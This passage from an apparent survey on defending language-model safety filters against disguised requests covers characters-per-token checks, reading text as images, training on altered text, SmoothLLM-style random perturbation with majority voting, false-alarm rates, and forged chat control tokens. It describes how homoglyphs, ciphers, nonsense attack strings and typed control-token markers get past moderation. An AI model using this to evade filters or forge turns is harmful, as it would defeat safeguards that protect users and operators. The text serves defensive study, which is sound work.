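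Zychlinski and Kainan propose measuring the average number of characters per token, which takes much less computation. The average is lower for unfamiliar strings. In one of their examples, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in ordinary English and 294 after a simple letter cipher, so the average falls from 613/128 ≈ 4.8 to 613/294 ≈ 2.1. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags anything below 2.92. The service has to tokenize the text anyway, so the check adds almost no work.

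Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, such as reversed text and text with digits in place of letters. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was right 99.6% of the time on four of the five encodings. The identical scores suggest that the filter made the same mistakes each time by wrongly flagging the same ordinary prompts. If so, it flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts, since these made up half of each comparison. The real rate may be higher, because they chose the limit using the same prompts.

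Zychlinski and Kainan altered whole prompts, so their test gives little evidence about requests with only a few changed letters. For text that is only partly altered, they suggest checking a few tokens at a time and show an example where this works.

The measure also fails for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. The filter therefore uses GPT-2's older tokenizer, which breaks their characters into bytes, to recognise these languages. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens. Each token displays as at least one character when decoded alone, so the decoded pieces have more characters in total than the original text. This keeps the filter from flagging ordinary Chinese, but it doesn't detect altered Chinese, the kind of text that made Wang and colleagues' moderators erratic.

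### Reading the text as an image

Turning text into an image and reading it back should defeat lookalike letters, because Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same in most fonts. The reader must then identify each letter from its shape and context, as a person would. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) applies this idea outside safety, in a system that finds spoken keywords in recordings. It represents the typed keyword as an image because lookalike letters have similar images even when their tokens are completely different.

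Wang and colleagues compared typed text with images on a balanced subset of 157 posts. They also tried a warning in the prompt that someone might have disguised the text. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct:

| Input | Characters split into parts | Parts swapped for lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6 | 76.2 |
| Text with a warning | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Image | 78.1 | 80.7 |
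| Image with a warning | 79.6 | 81.7 |

Neither images nor the warning came close to repairing the damage. Images helped with lookalikes but made split characters harder to read. That comparison is rough because only ten of the 12 models that read the text could take images. The warning always helped, but by at most 1.5 points.

Filters for images also have to cope with altered lettering. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector of harmful requests that combine pictures and text, and tests it on pictures of text in varied fonts, sizes and colours, some of them partly covered. Given one harmful and one harmless example, the detector ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. But the harmless examples were ordinary pictures with questions, so a detector could do well just by reacting to the drawn text. In a fairer test, where harmless requests were drawn in the same style, the detector again did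 better than the others tested.

### Training on altered text and reading bytes

A developer can also train a filter on altered examples. Wolf and colleagues' results for chat models suggest that this could work well, since training OLMo on recut harmful requests made it much harder to attack. A filter might even be easier to train this way than a chat model. Wolf and colleagues prove that varying the cuts in a prompt leaves the best achievable model unchanged, while varying them in the text the model must predict raises the lowest loss it can reach. The result for prompts applies to a filter that outputs only a label, because it takes recut text as input but never has to predict it.

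The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists related work in machine translation, where training on artificial errors helped systems handle real ones. But training protects best against the kinds of text it includes. Jain and colleagues added harmful requests written by people, paired with refusals, to a model's training data, and the nonsense-string attack still succeeded 95 to 96% of the time.

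The training data also needs harmless altered text. Otherwise a filter can score well by treating every unusual spelling as harmful, much as Llama 3.1 seemed to do with homoglyphs. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as a sign of harm in itself.

A filter that reads bytes avoids some of the mismatch, because changing a letter doesn't alter how the rest of the word is split. "Paypal" is six bytes long. Replacing both a's with Cyrillic а's makes it eight, but the bytes for the other four letters stay the same. The filter still has to learn that the two bytes of a Cyrillic а can stand for the single byte of a Latin a, and judging by Minixhofer and colleagues' converted models, it would probably need altered examples to do so. It also has to process several times as many items as a filter that reads tokens. Evidence is lacking on how such filters perform in practice.

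### Random changes and a majority vote

A defence from 2023 adds more alterations instead of removing them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that the nonsense strings stop working when a few of their characters change. Their method has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
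3. Use a judge, such as another model, to decide which answers are harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

Suppose that each changed copy independently breaks the attack with probability a. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies break it, so

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 11 and a = 0.7, at least six copies have to break the attack:

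| Copies that break the attack | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.132 |
| 7 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.257 |
| 9 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.093 |
| 11 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.922 |

Voting among 11 copies raises the chance of success from 70% for a single copy to 92.2%. But if a single copy succeeds only 30% of the time, voting lowers the chance to 7.8%.

The calculation also assumes that *a* is the same for every attack. If 70% of attacks always broke and 30% never did, *a* would still average 0.7, but the defence would stop 70% of attacks however many copies it made.

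With just two copies and a tenth of the characters replaced, the method cut the success rate of the nonsense strings from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Two copies are this effective because a tie counts as a success for the defence. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success declines gradually instead. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

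attack success = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack still works at most a small share of the time, ε, after k changes:

a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k characters of the attack string change)

In their example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters. On average, ten of the changes fall in the string, and about 98% of the time at least six do. With ε = 0.05, a is at least 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, high enough for a vote among ten copies to succeed almost every time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two older models with 7 billion parameters, and note that a more robust attack would need a larger k.

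Random errors disrupt altered text much less than they disrupt a nonsense string. The model can already read an attacker's misspelled request despite its errors, and a few more errors often leave it readable. So *a* may well be below one half, where voting makes matters worse. Robey and colleagues saw a milder version of this with an attack that rewords requests in natural language. Their defence only halved the attack's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. Random errors also made OLMo answer some harmful requests that it normally refuses.

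The defence also requires N times as much computation for every answer and makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewordings that keep the meaning, to reduce this loss. Rewording can also restore normal spelling in altered text.

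### False alarms and lost characters

Even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful disguised requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is disguised, and that the characters-per-token filter catches all of these but also flags 0.8% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would catch 1,000 disguised ones and flag about 8,000 ordinary ones, so about eight in nine alarms would be false.

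Those false alarms would affect some users more than others. Programmers paste in code and long identifiers, which have few characters per token, and rare surnames split into more pieces than common words. Many people also type their language in Latin letters for convenience. One Russian user in Ryskina and colleagues' data wrote "4to mowet bit' ly4we?" for "Что может быть лучше?" ("What can be better?"), using 4 for ч because the two look alike. A filter that checks for digits in place of letters would flag this harmless question as disguised text.

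Cleaning altered text instead of blocking it causes problems whenever the exact characters matter. If a user asks for help with a password rule, a formula, a misspelled name or a suspicious web address, a defence that silently corrects the input removes the characters they are asking about.

*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) studies how typed text can turn into the special control tokens that chat models use to mark where each speaker's turn begins. A user who produces one of these tokens can forge a turn. In a test without any defence, 27.3% of 16,415 altered versions of the tokens' written markers produced a real control token. Filters that find and remove the markers stopped every forged token, but they also prevent a model from copying or counting the markers when a programmer asks about them. The paper's own method gives control tokens no written form, so typed text can never produce one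 and nothing has to be deleted.

Misspelled requests have no such clean solution, but a service can limit the damage by reserving defences that lower answer quality for suspicious text. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the requests that a filter flags, without blocking any outright, and the service can answer the rest as typed. If the filter flags 8.9% of harmless requests and paraphrasing lowers the quality of those answers by 10%, the average loss across harmless requests is 0.089 × 10% ≈ 0.9%.
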